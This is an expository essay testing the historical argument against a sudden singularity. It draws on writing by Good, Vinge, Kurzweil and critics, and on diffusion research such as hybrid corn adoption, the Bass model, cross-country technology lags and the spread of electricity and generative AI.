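# Whether technologies have always spread gradually, and whether any sudden event has changed human bodies or minds

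## The argument from history against a sudden singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence beyond the human level changes the world too fast and too deeply for earlier expectations to hold. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows without limit, as a fraction does when its denominator shrinks to zero. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have applied the word to history in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology accelerating toward a point beyond which human affairs, as people knew them, could not continue. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which made the idea famous, quotes this recollection.

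Some people who doubt that such a point is coming argue that machines cannot think, or that computer hardware will stop improving. Others take no position on computers and appeal to history. Their argument, put into premises, is this:

1. New technologies have spread gradually, usually reaching the well-off first.
2. No brief event has fundamentally changed human psychology or physiology.
3. The future will resemble the past in these respects.
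4. Therefore a sudden singularity is implausible.

The argument is inductive, so true premises would make its conclusion likely but not certain. Economists, historians and biologists can check premises 1 and 2 against records, but nobody can check premise 3 that way, and its word "resemble" can be read in two ways. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also reasons from history but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that people wrongly expect change to continue at its present pace, and that the record shows the pace doubling about every decade. On his reading, a future that resembles the past keeps speeding up. A sceptic therefore has to say which will continue, the slow spread of particular technologies or the trend in the overall pace of change, and defend the choice.

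### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

At least three different predictions go by the name "singularity". In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorts them into schools and complains that people mash them into "Singularity paste". He notes that the schools' modest claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trends to 2099 cannot also hold that the world after superhuman intelligence is unpredictable.

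The oldest of the predictions comes from the British statistician Irving John Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good defines this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good calls the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

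Yudkowsky compares self-improving intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement in intelligence makes possible, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size. One initial improvement then yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in all. If *k* is 0.5, the total is 2, and if *k* is 0.9, it is 10. If *k* is 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the process continues until something physical stops it. One would expect a long record of modest gains while *k* stays below 1, but one cannot tell from that record whether machines that design machines would push *k* to 1 or above.

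Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, predicted at a NASA symposium in March 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy with evolution that the change would be fast. Animals adapt hardly faster than natural selection works, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would open a comparable gap with humans. Vinge wrote that the old rules would disappear "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He was not certain it would be that fast, but he thought the change would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he wondered what the world would look like a month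 or two, or a day or two, after it began.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history", in which people become vastly smarter by merging with their technology. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) predicts that AI will pass human levels by the end of the decade, become superintelligent during the 2030s, and by 2045 connect directly to human brains and multiply their intelligence a millionfold. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, this would happen through brain–computer interfaces that extend the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, with what Kurzweil calls "layers of virtual neurons" in the cloud.

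Premise 2, that no brief event has transformed human minds or bodies, bears directly only on Kurzweil's prediction. He expects human brains to work differently by a certain date, so it is fair to ask whether anything like that has happened before. Good's explosion takes place among machines and could happen without changing any human body or brain.

Vinge lists four routes to superhuman intelligence. Two involve people, either through computer interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman or through biological improvement of the human intellect. Premise 2 gives some reason to doubt these two routes, but not the other two, in which computers or networks "wake up". The outcome he describes also doesn't require altered humans. In a 1995 interview with Wired, archived by Elon University, Vinge said the closest analogy was the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom. That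 rise transformed the prospects of chimpanzees and whales without changing their physiology. Knowing that no brief event had ever altered chimpanzee bodies would not have helped a chimpanzee predict it.

The argument is also awkward to aim at Kurzweil, because he does not think his singularity is sudden in the strict sense. He concedes that there is no mathematical discontinuity and that growth rates stay finite; the break exists only from the limited viewpoint of people living through it. Kurzweil therefore predicts changed brains as part of a smooth curve several decades long, while the writer who says "blink of an eye" does not depend on changed brains. Popular accounts tend to combine the two ideas. *A futurist post* (2010), a blog entry, quotes a primer from the science and science-fiction site io9 in which the singularity is both extremely fast and a transformation of everything "from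 our bodies and families to our governments and economies". A reader who starts from that definition would naturally look for an objection in the history of human bodies.

### Two sceptics who argue from history

A few months later, the same site, io9, published a well-known objection, Annalee Newitz's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*. It had appeared by 14 October 2010, when Boing Boing's *The Singularity won't be heaven* (2010) discussed it under Newitz's name. Newitz gives the same reason for disbelieving in the singularity and in Heaven, and cites an enthusiast who expected potato chips to induce sublime ecstasy once technology had heightened the senses. Newitz responds with two cases from history.

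One case is penicillin, which Newitz calls a "Singularity-level technology" because it extended life and revolutionised medicine. Newitz writes that bacteria then mutated, infections became more severe, and in the long term the drug left people just as vulnerable to disease as before. That last claim is much too strong to make without figures, and Newitz offers none. It is also hard to reconcile with the statement that penicillin extended life. The other case is industrialisation. Pamphleteers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries promised an age of leisure, but when Friedrich Engels walked through Manchester in the mid-nineteenth century, he found lives wrecked by pollution and factory cities.

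Both cases support Newitz's lesson that big inventions solve some problems and create others nobody foresaw. That is a reason not to expect paradise, but it leaves open how fast and how deep a transformation might be. On depth, Newitz is closer to the believers than the essay's title suggests. Newitz writes that it is only a slight exaggeration to say people no longer live on the planet of 1750, and grants that anyone who lived forever would first have become a very different creature. Boing Boing's writer took the complaint to be that singularity enthusiasts are not weird enough, because they assume technology will advance far enough to help and then stop before it disrupts, much as record companies foresaw a disc player in every room but not the copying of the discs. The comparison with Heaven also fits Vinge poorly, since he counts human extinction among the possible results.

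Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, makes a case closer to the numbered argument. In *Singular Simplicity*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Nordmann (2008) denies that technological progress has accelerated at all. He was born in 1956 and thinks he has seen less technological progress than his parents did, let alone his grandparents. During his grandmother's life, from the 1880s to the 1960s, electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, the atomic bomb, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics arrived, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell, by his figure, 80 percent. He argues that the famous chart of productivity, which is flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply, records the spread of capitalism, and that new markets and a finer division of labour are not the same thing as technical progress.

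Nordmann also attacks the extrapolation of trends. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute from brain to computer, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would match speech by 2020. But the forecast depends heavily on the curve chosen, and two data points are too few to establish which curve is right. A straight line through Nordmann's figures reaches about 173 bits a minute in 2020, or some 22 letters, far slower than speech. If the twentyfold gain repeats every four years instead, the 2020 figure is about 1.4 million bits a minute, hundreds of times faster than speech. Nordmann's own objection was that both projections leave out the great concentration a user needed to send each bit.

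The argument from history gives good reason to distrust predicted dates. It weakens Kurzweil's case, which rests on the curves, and Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, which he based largely on the trend in hardware. Good's forecast has already failed, since he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. But his reasoning about what such a machine would do doesn't depend on past acceleration. Nordmann mentions the idea of machines that perfect themselves but does not answer it. His evidence for a slowdown is also thin, because it comes from one family's experience and depends on which inventions he chooses to list. Taken at face value, the grandmother's life shows that enormous changes can happen within a single lifetime, which counts against the claim that change is always slow.

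Neither Newitz nor Nordmann establishes the premises of the argument from history. Newitz provides no measurements. Nordmann gives one mortality figure, without a source, and mentions that in 1924 his grandmother was among the first in her neighbourhood to own a car. That detail fits the haves-first pattern, the tendency of new technology to reach richer or better-connected people before others.

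### Four tests for a turning point

Premise 2 is easy to defend if "fundamentally" can mean anything its defender likes. To make it a claim that evidence could overturn, one can define a turning point as a change that passes four tests:

- **Brief.** The change takes at most one generation, roughly thirty years.
- **Population-wide.** It reaches most people in the population in question, and not only an elite or the inhabitants of one town.
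- **Deep.** It alters how bodies or minds work, in a way that someone could measure. New knowledge, new opinions and shared memories do not qualify.
- **Lasting.** The difference persists after the event itself is over.

The Apollo 11 moon landing of July 1969 is an easy case to test. It was brief, since the whole mission took eight days. Many millions of people watched it on television, so it can count as population-wide for the sake of argument, though much of the world had no set. It fails on depth, because viewers had the same lifespans, immune systems and powers of memory and reasoning the week after as the week before. Some took up careers in science because of it, and nearly all remembered it, but a new memory is not a change in how the mind works. No bodily or mental change occurred, so none could last. Nordmann, who remembers seeing men walk on the moon, says that little came of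 it.

By contrast, the change in the example of Nordmann's grandmother was deep but slow. Child mortality fell by 80 percent across whole countries, and the fall has lasted, but it took about eighty years, or nearly three generations, which is too long to count as sudden. Premise 2 therefore depends heavily on the requirement that the change happen within a generation. Anyone who extended that limit to a long lifetime would have to accept that a fundamental change in human physiology had already happened in recent history.

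### Three clocks

"Sudden" is also ambiguous, because people apply it to three processes that run at different speeds: the invention of a capability, its diffusion (its spread through a population), and the change it causes in human beings. Carl Benz, for example, patented his motor car in 1886, but nearly forty years later Nordmann's grandmother could still be one of the first owners on her street. The effects of cars on human bodies, through less walking and more exhaust fumes, took longer still and are harder to date.

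Technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, which can make a steady process look abrupt. Kurzweil's example is the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s without the general public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and the public did notice. The network quadrupled both times, but public attention follows the absolute number of users. Someone who dates the internet's arrival from the second period is therefore dating when the public noticed it.

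Vinge distinguished invention from diffusion more carefully than many of his critics have. He wrote that without superhuman intelligence, the world would get a glut of technical riches "never properly absorbed", so he accepted that people can invent things faster than they can adopt them. But he thought absorption was speeding up, because radical ideas had once taken decades to enter the culture and now seemed to take about eighteen months. He acknowledged that this might only be his own imagination fading with age.

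Good and Vinge predict a burst of invention, but the evidence for premise 1 concerns how technologies spread, and the evidence for premise 2 concerns change in people. To apply this evidence to their predictions, a sceptic must add a claim that the numbered argument leaves out, that a new capability changes the world only as fast as people adopt it. This is nearly true of consumer goods, since a telephone does little for a household that doesn't have one. But it is false of the atomic bomb, which Nordmann lists among the things his grandmother lived to see, because the bomb changed everyone's situation at once even though only a few governments had it.

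The main disagreement is whether a superhuman machine would be more like the telephone, which spread gradually, or the atomic bomb, which had sudden effects. It would not need millions of buyers before it could design its successor, but it might need new hardware, which takes time to make. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates the feedback loops by their delays. Better software has to wait only for new AI models to be trained, while more chips have to wait for factories to be built. An explosion confined to software could therefore happen faster than any past technology has spread, but one that depended on factories would face some of the same delays that slowed the spread of electricity and the car.

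## How a technology spreads from its first users to everyone

People often take years to adopt a technology that is on sale and works better than what they have. Much of what economists and sociologists know about this delay comes from studies of hybrid corn (maize), which replaced ordinary corn across the American Midwest in the 1930s and early 1940s. The wind carries pollen between plants in a field of ordinary corn, and farmers used to save seed from their best ears. To make a hybrid, a breeder fertilises plants with their own pollen for several generations, which produces pure but weak lines. Crossing unrelated lines restores vigour, and some of the crosses do better than the original corn. Seed saved from a hybrid crop is of little use, so farmers have to buy new seed every year.

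### Interviews in Iowa

The classic study is a 1943 article on hybrid corn seed by the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, Gross's job was to interview 300 farmers in the communities of Scranton and Grand Junction. The state's agricultural experiment station paid for the work because it wanted farmers to take up later inventions too. Ryan and Gross's longer account, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, reports that the seed left the experimental stage in about 1927 and that practically every Iowa farmer was using it a little over ten years later. They considered this extremely rapid for a farming practice. Even so, some Iowans planted hybrids at least ten years before others.

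The late adopters had mostly heard of the seed long before they used it. The average Iowa farmer took seven years to go from awareness to adoption, according to *How Farm People Accept New Ideas* (Iowa State College Agricultural Extension Service, 1955), which divides the process into five stages: awareness, interest, evaluation, trial and adoption. Salesmen did much to make farmers aware of hybrid corn. But when farmers were weighing up a new idea, they usually turned to neighbours and friends, because they found the mass media too general and suspected a business interest behind some of what they read. They then tried the seed on a small scale, planting perhaps one bushel in the first year. Corn gives one harvest a year, so each trial took a season, and odd weather could easily make the result misleading.

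The seven-year average is approximate because the dates in such studies come from farmers' memories of decisions sometimes made more than ten years earlier. But the caution it implies fits the planting records. Griliches (1960) points out in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that almost no farmer planted all his corn acreage with hybrid seed the first time he tried it.

### Profit and the speed of adoption

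The economist Zvi Griliches wanted to know why hybrid corn took over faster in some places than in others. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve, the simplest mathematical form of the S-curve, to the records of each state and of smaller districts:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here P(t) is the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in year t. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off; b is the slope, which measures the speed of adoption; and a sets when adoption starts. A slope of 1.00 means a district takes four years to go from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling, and a slope of 0.5 means it takes eight.

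Griliches explained all three numbers largely by profit. He dated the start in each area to the year hybrids reached 10 percent of the acreage, which was 1936 in parts of Iowa but after 1948 in parts of Alabama and Georgia. The South started later partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each climate and soil, and seed companies went first to the areas with the largest markets. Good southern hybrids began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so some of what looks like slow adoption was due to a lack of suitable seed.

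Once good seed was available, farmers switched faster where they stood to gain more. Griliches estimated that hybrids raised yields by about 15 to 20 percent almost everywhere. A gain of 20 percent adds ten bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only four on land that yields 20. A larger gain gives farmers more reason to switch, and they need fewer seasons to notice it when comparing two fields. The share of land eventually planted with hybrids was also higher where the gain was larger. By 1959 hybrids covered close to 100 percent of the acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30 to 60 percent in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where they were not profitable on the poorer land.

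Sociologists had looked instead at education, personality and social standing, which do help explain why some individuals adopt before others. Griliches tested whether measures of living standards could explain the differences between states and found that they could not. He admitted that the two accounts are hard to separate, because poor people and poor corn land usually go together in the United States. His best counterexample was the western plains, where farmers were slow to adopt but not especially poor.

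The economic historian Richard Sutch disputes this account's premise that hybrids were clearly the better buy from the beginning. His 2008 paper, *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, examines field trials in which volunteer farmers grew both kinds of corn side by side. In 164 of 166 comparisons between 1926 and 1940, the hybrids yielded at least 1 percent more on average. But higher yields did not guarantee higher profits, and Sutch argues that hybrids had no unambiguous economic advantage when farmers planted in 1936. He credits the early adoptions to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still held a financial interest in it. In his account, later adopters switched after the droughts of 1934 and 1936 because one experimental hybrid had withstood them well. The economists Meyers and Rhode also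 find that drought sped up adoption, though only several years later.

Sutch's objection is serious for the first few years, since none of the sources Griliches cited for the yield advantage covered 1932 to 1936. It matters less for the comparison between regions, because most of them switched later, when the hybrids had improved. It also means that some of the farmers who waited were being sensible. The change was quick once it began. Hybrids went from 0.7 percent of Iowa's corn acreage in 1933 to 99.5 percent in 1943, and from about 0.1 percent of the whole country's in 1933 to 96.3 percent in 1960.

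### Rogers's categories

People may be slow to adopt a technology even when its benefit is dramatic. Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard textbook on the subject, gives the example of scurvy. In 1601 Captain James Lancaster sailed for India with four ships and gave the crew of one of them three teaspoonfuls of lemon juice a day. Those men stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died by halfway through the voyage. In 1747 the naval physician James Lind cured scurvy patients with oranges and lemons within days. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795, and the merchant fleet did not follow until 1865. Rogers blames the delay on rival remedies that had their own supporters and on Lind's lack of standing in naval medicine.

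Rogers writes that when the navy acted, it wiped out scurvy immediately. The Admiralty decided for all the sailors, so they did not have to be persuaded one by one. After a delay of 194 years, the change was abrupt, and the adoption curve for individual sailors would look more like a step than an S.

Most of Rogers's work concerns people who decide for themselves. He sorts them by how far their date of adoption lies from the average date, measured in standard deviations (the usual statistical measure of spread):

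| Category | Share of adopters | Date of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | More than two standard deviations before the average |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | One to two before |
| Early majority | 34% | Up to one before |
| Late majority | 34% | Up to one after |
| Laggards | 16% | More than one after |

The shares are roughly those of a bell curve cut at these points. The same percentages would apply if everyone adopted within a week, so they are not evidence that 16 percent of people are backward. The curve shows no gap between the last early adopter and the first member of the early majority. The Iowa State College Agricultural Extension Service divided people differently, with "community adoption leaders" and "local adoption leaders" in the middle and a class for people who never adopt, whom Rogers's table leaves out.

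A person's adopter category also depends on the population they are compared with. A farmer in a late-adopting district of Alabama who first planted hybrid corn in 1948 was among the early adopters there, although nearly all of Iowa's corn had been hybrid for five years. The early groups tend to differ from the late ones, for instance in schooling and farm size, but only in degree.

### Copying and price

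Two quite different mechanisms can produce an S-curve. The first is contagion, in which people adopt because others have. Sutch credits the economist Edwin Mansfield with a model of this kind, borrowed from the study of epidemics, in which a person becomes more likely to switch as more neighbours do. If F is the share who have adopted, and b measures how readily people copy, then

dF/dt = b × F × (1 − F)

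The left side is the speed at which F grows. Growth is slow at first because there are few people to copy, and slow at the end because few are left to persuade. With b equal to 1 a year, F grows at about 1 percentage point a year when 1 percent have adopted, 25 points a year at the halfway mark, and 1 point a year at 99 percent. The solution is the logistic curve that Griliches fitted, with a ceiling of 100 percent.

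In the second mechanism, each person has a threshold, the most that the technology is worth to them, and buys when the price falls below it, regardless of what others do. Suppose households value a new machine at $500 on average, with most valuations fairly near that figure, and the price starts at $700 and falls by $50 a year. About 2 percent of households buy at $700. The share that have bought reaches 12 percent after two years, when the price is $600, 50 percent after four years, 88 percent after six and 98 percent after eight. Sales peak in the middle because the price is then passing through the range where most valuations lie.

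These figures assume that the valuations follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution with a scale of $50. The share of owners is then 1 / (1 + e^((price − 500)/50)). When the price is 700 − 50t, this becomes 1 / (1 + e^(4 − t)). A contagion with b equal to 1 that starts from the same 2 percent follows the same formula. Someone who saw only the yearly totals could not tell whether these households had copied their neighbours or responded to the price.

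To tell contagion from thresholds, a researcher needs other evidence, such as prices, profits, or who talked to whom. Farmers deciding whether to plant hybrid corn consulted their neighbours, which suggests contagion. But adoption was faster where the gain was larger, and Griliches, looking back on the work later, described rising relative yields and the falling price of the technology as major driving forces, which fits thresholds better. Both probably contributed, since a large profit on one farm is also easier for the neighbours to notice.

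If the machine's price fell overnight from $700 to $300 and the makers could supply everyone, ownership in the threshold model would jump from 2 to 98 percent at once. In the contagion model, with b unchanged, that rise would still take eight years. Some S-curves may therefore only reflect how slowly prices fell, so even a long record of them cannot establish that a cheap and abundant technology would spread slowly.

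### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model that adds a second source of adoption to contagion. Some people adopt on their own account, perhaps because of an advertisement or a news report, and others adopt because people around them have:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The coefficient of innovation, p, is the yearly rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so independently of other users. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures the influence of those users; it adds qF to the rate, so it counts for more as adoption spreads. If nobody has adopted at the start, the share at time t is

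F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Researchers who fitted the model to many products found average values of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, with time in years, so p + q is 0.41 and q/p is about 12.7. Setting F(t) to 0.1 gives e^(−0.41t) = 0.397, so 10 percent have adopted after 2.3 years. The same calculation gives 11.8 years for 90 percent. Adoption is fastest at ln(q/p)/(p + q), or 6.2 years, when 46 percent have adopted and about 11 percent of the population is joining each year. Only about a fifth of people adopt independently, but the process could not start without them, because at first there is nobody to imitate.

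Now double both coefficients, to 0.06 and 0.76:

| Stage | p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | p = 0.06, q = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% have adopted | 2.3 years | 1.1 years |
| Fastest adoption (46% have adopted) | 6.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 90% have adopted | 11.8 years | 5.9 years |

Doubling both coefficients, p and q, halves the time needed to reach any given level of adoption. This is because t appears in the formula only multiplied by p + q, which doubles, while the ratio q/p stays the same. The curve keeps its shape, and only its time scale changes. Multiplying the original coefficients by a hundred also preserves the shape, but 90 percent of people then adopt within about six weeks.

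Adoption speed varies a good deal even among ordinary products. Typical estimates run from 0.01 to 0.03 for p and from 0.3 to 0.5 for q. Reaching 90 percent adoption takes about 18 years at the low end of both ranges and under ten years at the high end.

The names of the Bass model's coefficients can mislead. When p is close to zero, the curve is nearly logistic, so a researcher who fitted it to households that were each waiting for a lower price would report a large coefficient of "imitation" even if nobody imitated anyone. Bass found that his model fitted almost every product launch he examined, even when the sellers' prices and advertising differed. This makes it useful for forecasting sales, but its fit is weak evidence about why people bought.

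An S-curve shows the order of events but not how long they take. Premise 1 of the argument from history, that new technologies have spread gradually, must therefore specify a number of years, based on measured adoption times. Iowa's change of seed followed a textbook S-curve and was nearly complete within ten years, well under the thirty-year limit for a turning point. Even the national figures, from 1933 to 1960, fit within that limit.

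Whether a technology seems to have spread slowly or quickly depends on the starting date as well as the shape of the curve. Sutch reports that two breeders published the first crosses between pure lines of corn in 1908, that a practical version followed in 1917–18, and that commercial sales began in 1925. Hybrid corn took 35 years to cover Iowa if counted from 1908, but ten if counted from 1933.

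### Inventions that never spread

Researchers mostly study technologies that succeeded. Ryan and Gross chose hybrid corn partly because its success was remarkable, and marketing scholars can fit a complete sales curve only to products that sold. Diffusion researchers call the resulting slant pro-innovation bias.

Rogers describes one failure that did get attention, a campaign to persuade the villagers of Los Molinas in Peru to boil their drinking water. A health worker called Nelida spent two years visiting the village's 200 families. She concentrated on 21 of them, visited each 15 to 25 times, and persuaded 11. By local custom only the sick drank boiled water, and one of the women who took up the practice was a highlander whose neighbours shunned her as an outsider, although she had lived in the village for years. Hardly anyone copied the families who started boiling their water. In the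 Bass model, Nelida's visits were the outside influence, p, and the rate of imitation, q, stayed close to zero.

Cases like this rarely enter the averages, so the usual values of p and q describe successful inventions and make a typical invention seem to spread faster and more completely than it does. To that extent, the bias hides evidence that would help the sceptic. But it also encourages people to blame users for every delay. The Iowa farmers who held back before 1936 look like laggards only because hybrid corn succeeded, and their caution would have looked like good judgement if it had failed.

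## How long technologies have taken to spread

Hybrid corn took ten years to cover Iowa, but one crop in one state is not enough to establish the number of years that premise 1 needs. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri estimated how 25 major technologies of the last two centuries, from mechanised spindles to the internet, spread through 139 countries. They separately measured the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and the intensity of use, which is how much the country uses the technology once it has arrived. A country whose only telephones are in its capital's ministries has adopted the telephone, but at a very low intensity.

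### Reading lags off the curves

Historians cannot always say when a technology first reached a country, so Comin and Mestieri inferred the date from later records. For each country they took a yearly measure of the technology, such as the number of telephone lines or the tons of steel made in electric furnaces, and compared it with national income. On a logarithmic scale, the curves have much the same shape in every country, rising steeply at first and then settling into a steady climb. If a country started later, its curve is shifted to the right, and the size of that shift gives the adoption lag. The curve is lower if the country uses the technology less, and this vertical shift gives the intensity of use.

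The lag comes from one term in their equation, which is proportional to

ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the current year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The slope of a logarithm is one divided by the quantity inside it, so this part of the curve climbs four times as fast five years after arrival as 20 years after. If a machine was invented in 1880 and a country's curve in 1930 is flattening at the rate typical of ten years after arrival, the machine must have arrived there in about 1920, a lag of 40 years.

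Once the curve has straightened, its height shows the intensity. Comin and Mestieri adjust for income, so a poor country doesn't score low merely because its people can afford less. Their method assumes that the curves bend in the same way in every country. When they let the bend vary between countries, they found no statistically significant departure from this assumption in 94 percent of cases.

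They had records for 1,841 country-technology pairs and kept the 1,189 whose estimated lag was precise and did not place the arrival well before the invention. In these cases, a technology took an average of 42 years to arrive. A tenth of the lags were 8 years or less, and a tenth were 82 years or more.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity (Western level = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
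| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 years | 71 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47 |

In Comin and Mestieri's table of results, the average intensity across all 25 technologies and all countries is 47 percent of the level in 17 Western countries, a group that includes Japan. Their introduction gives 47 percent as the figure for non-Western countries, but the table implies about 36 percent for those countries.

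### Lags converged while intensity diverged

Comin and Mestieri then asked how both measures changed with the date of invention. For a technology invented in 1820, their fitted line gives a typical lag of about 37 years in Western countries and 79 years elsewhere. For one invented in 1980, it gives about 11 years in the West and 14 or 15 elsewhere. The gap between the two groups shrank from 42 years to about four.

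The gap in intensity of use, however, widened. On the fitted line, non-Western use is 55 percent of the Western level for a technology from 1820 and 25 percent for one from 1980. Comin's 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution, *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, gives the example of the internet, whose penetration in the median non-Western country was about a third of the Western level. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the non-Western average in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how technology spread account for three quarters of that increase.

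The fall in lags is the clearer of the two trends. Outside the West, the date of invention accounts for 41 percent of the variation in lags (in logarithms) but only 11 percent of the variation in intensity. Cars, for instance, have a lower average intensity than personal computers, which were invented nearly ninety years later.

The fall in lags is partly an effect of when the records stop. The data set dates from 2009, so the longest lag it could record for the internet was 26 years, and countries that had not adopted a technology are left out of its average. But this cannot explain the whole decline. The oxygen furnace, used in steelmaking, dates from 1950, so lags of almost sixty years could have been recorded, yet its average is 13 years. All seven technologies in the sample invented since 1950 have average lags below 20 years.

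The average lag of 42 years is therefore a poor guide to recent inventions. But the lags measure only how long a technology takes to reach a country. A country can have power stations for decades before most of its homes have electric light, and its industries can take decades more to make good use of electricity.

### Rebuilding the factory around the motor

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used factory electrification to help explain why computers had so far done so little for measured productivity. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opened in New York in 1882, but American factories ran mainly on steam and water power for many more years.

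In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a shaft that ran along the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft down to the machines. The machines had to stand within reach of the shaft. Long shafts wasted power through friction, so owners kept them short by stacking the work on several floors. Much of the apparatus had to turn even when only a few machines were in use. Many of the first owners to electrify put a large electric motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This could save some fuel, but the factory worked much as it had before.

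The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them, and a worker could stop one without stopping the rest. Single-storey buildings became practical, and removing the overhead shafts made room for cranes and better lighting. These changes required a new building or the gutting of an old one, so an owner whose steam factory still ran well had good reason to wait. Architects and managers also had to learn how to design these factories. American manufacturing productivity accelerated in the 1920s, about forty years after Pearl Street opened, once manufacturers had rebuilt many of their factories around electric motors.

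Electric motors supplied about a tenth of American factory power in 1904, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, by Esposito and Zhang (2026) of the AI company micro1. The paper puts this eight years after electricity became usable, which it dates to the 1896 transmission line from Niagara to Buffalo. Counting from the opening of the Pearl Street power station in 1882, it took 22 years.

An old firm's reluctance to rebuild matters less if new firms can replace it. Esposito and Zhang report that firms that first hired workers in 1978 or later accounted for 42 percent of American payroll jobs by 1998. Their figures don't measure how much of this turnover computers caused, but they give a rough idea of how quickly new firms replace old ones. After two decades of rapid computerisation, the older firms still had more than half the jobs.

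### American homes from electricity to AI

Esposito and Zhang compare four technologies by counting the years from what they call the first usable product. For generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, they start with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in February 2019. By their account, 39 to 45 percent of American adults were using generative AI five or six years later. The table gives the time each technology took to reach that range. The start dates are from Esposito and Zhang, except the internet's invention date, which is from Comin and Mestieri. The remaining intervals were calculated by subtraction.

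| Technology and measure | Reached 39–45% | From invention or breakthrough | From first usable product | From mass-market product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity: homes with electric service | 1922 | 40 years (Pearl Street, 1882) | 26 years (Niagara line, 1896) | None given |
| Personal computer: households owning one | 1999 | 28 years (microprocessor, 1971) | 22 years (Apple II and rivals, 1977) | 18 years (IBM PC, 1981) |
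| Internet: households with access | 2000 | 17 years (1983) | 5 years (commercial internet, 1995) | None given |
| Generative AI: adults aged 18–64 using it | 2024 | 12 years (AlexNet, 2012) | 5 years (GPT-2, 2019) | Under 2 years (ChatGPT, 2022) |

AlexNet was an image-recognition program whose success in 2012 persuaded many researchers that neural networks could work at scale. Esposito and Zhang do not include the telephone. Comin and Mestieri include it, but they compare the number of lines with national income, so their figures do not give the share of American homes that had a telephone.

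Generative AI spread fastest, or tied for fastest, from every start date, but the size of its lead depends on the date used. It spread a little over twice as fast as the personal computer counting from the breakthrough, about four times as fast counting from the first usable product, and at least nine times as fast counting from the mass-market product. It tied with the internet counting from the first usable product.

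Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI has spread quickly at work, but not at an unprecedented rate. Two of their start dates favor that conclusion. They date AI from GPT-2, which mainly interested researchers and programmers, whereas people could buy an Apple II and take it home. Counting GPT-2 as "usable" is generous, and it adds nearly four years to AI's age. They date electricity from Niagara, which makes it 14 years younger than if they had started with Pearl Street, which sold electric light to customers from 1882. Both choices make AI look less exceptional, though one might first suspect people from an AI company of the opposite bias.

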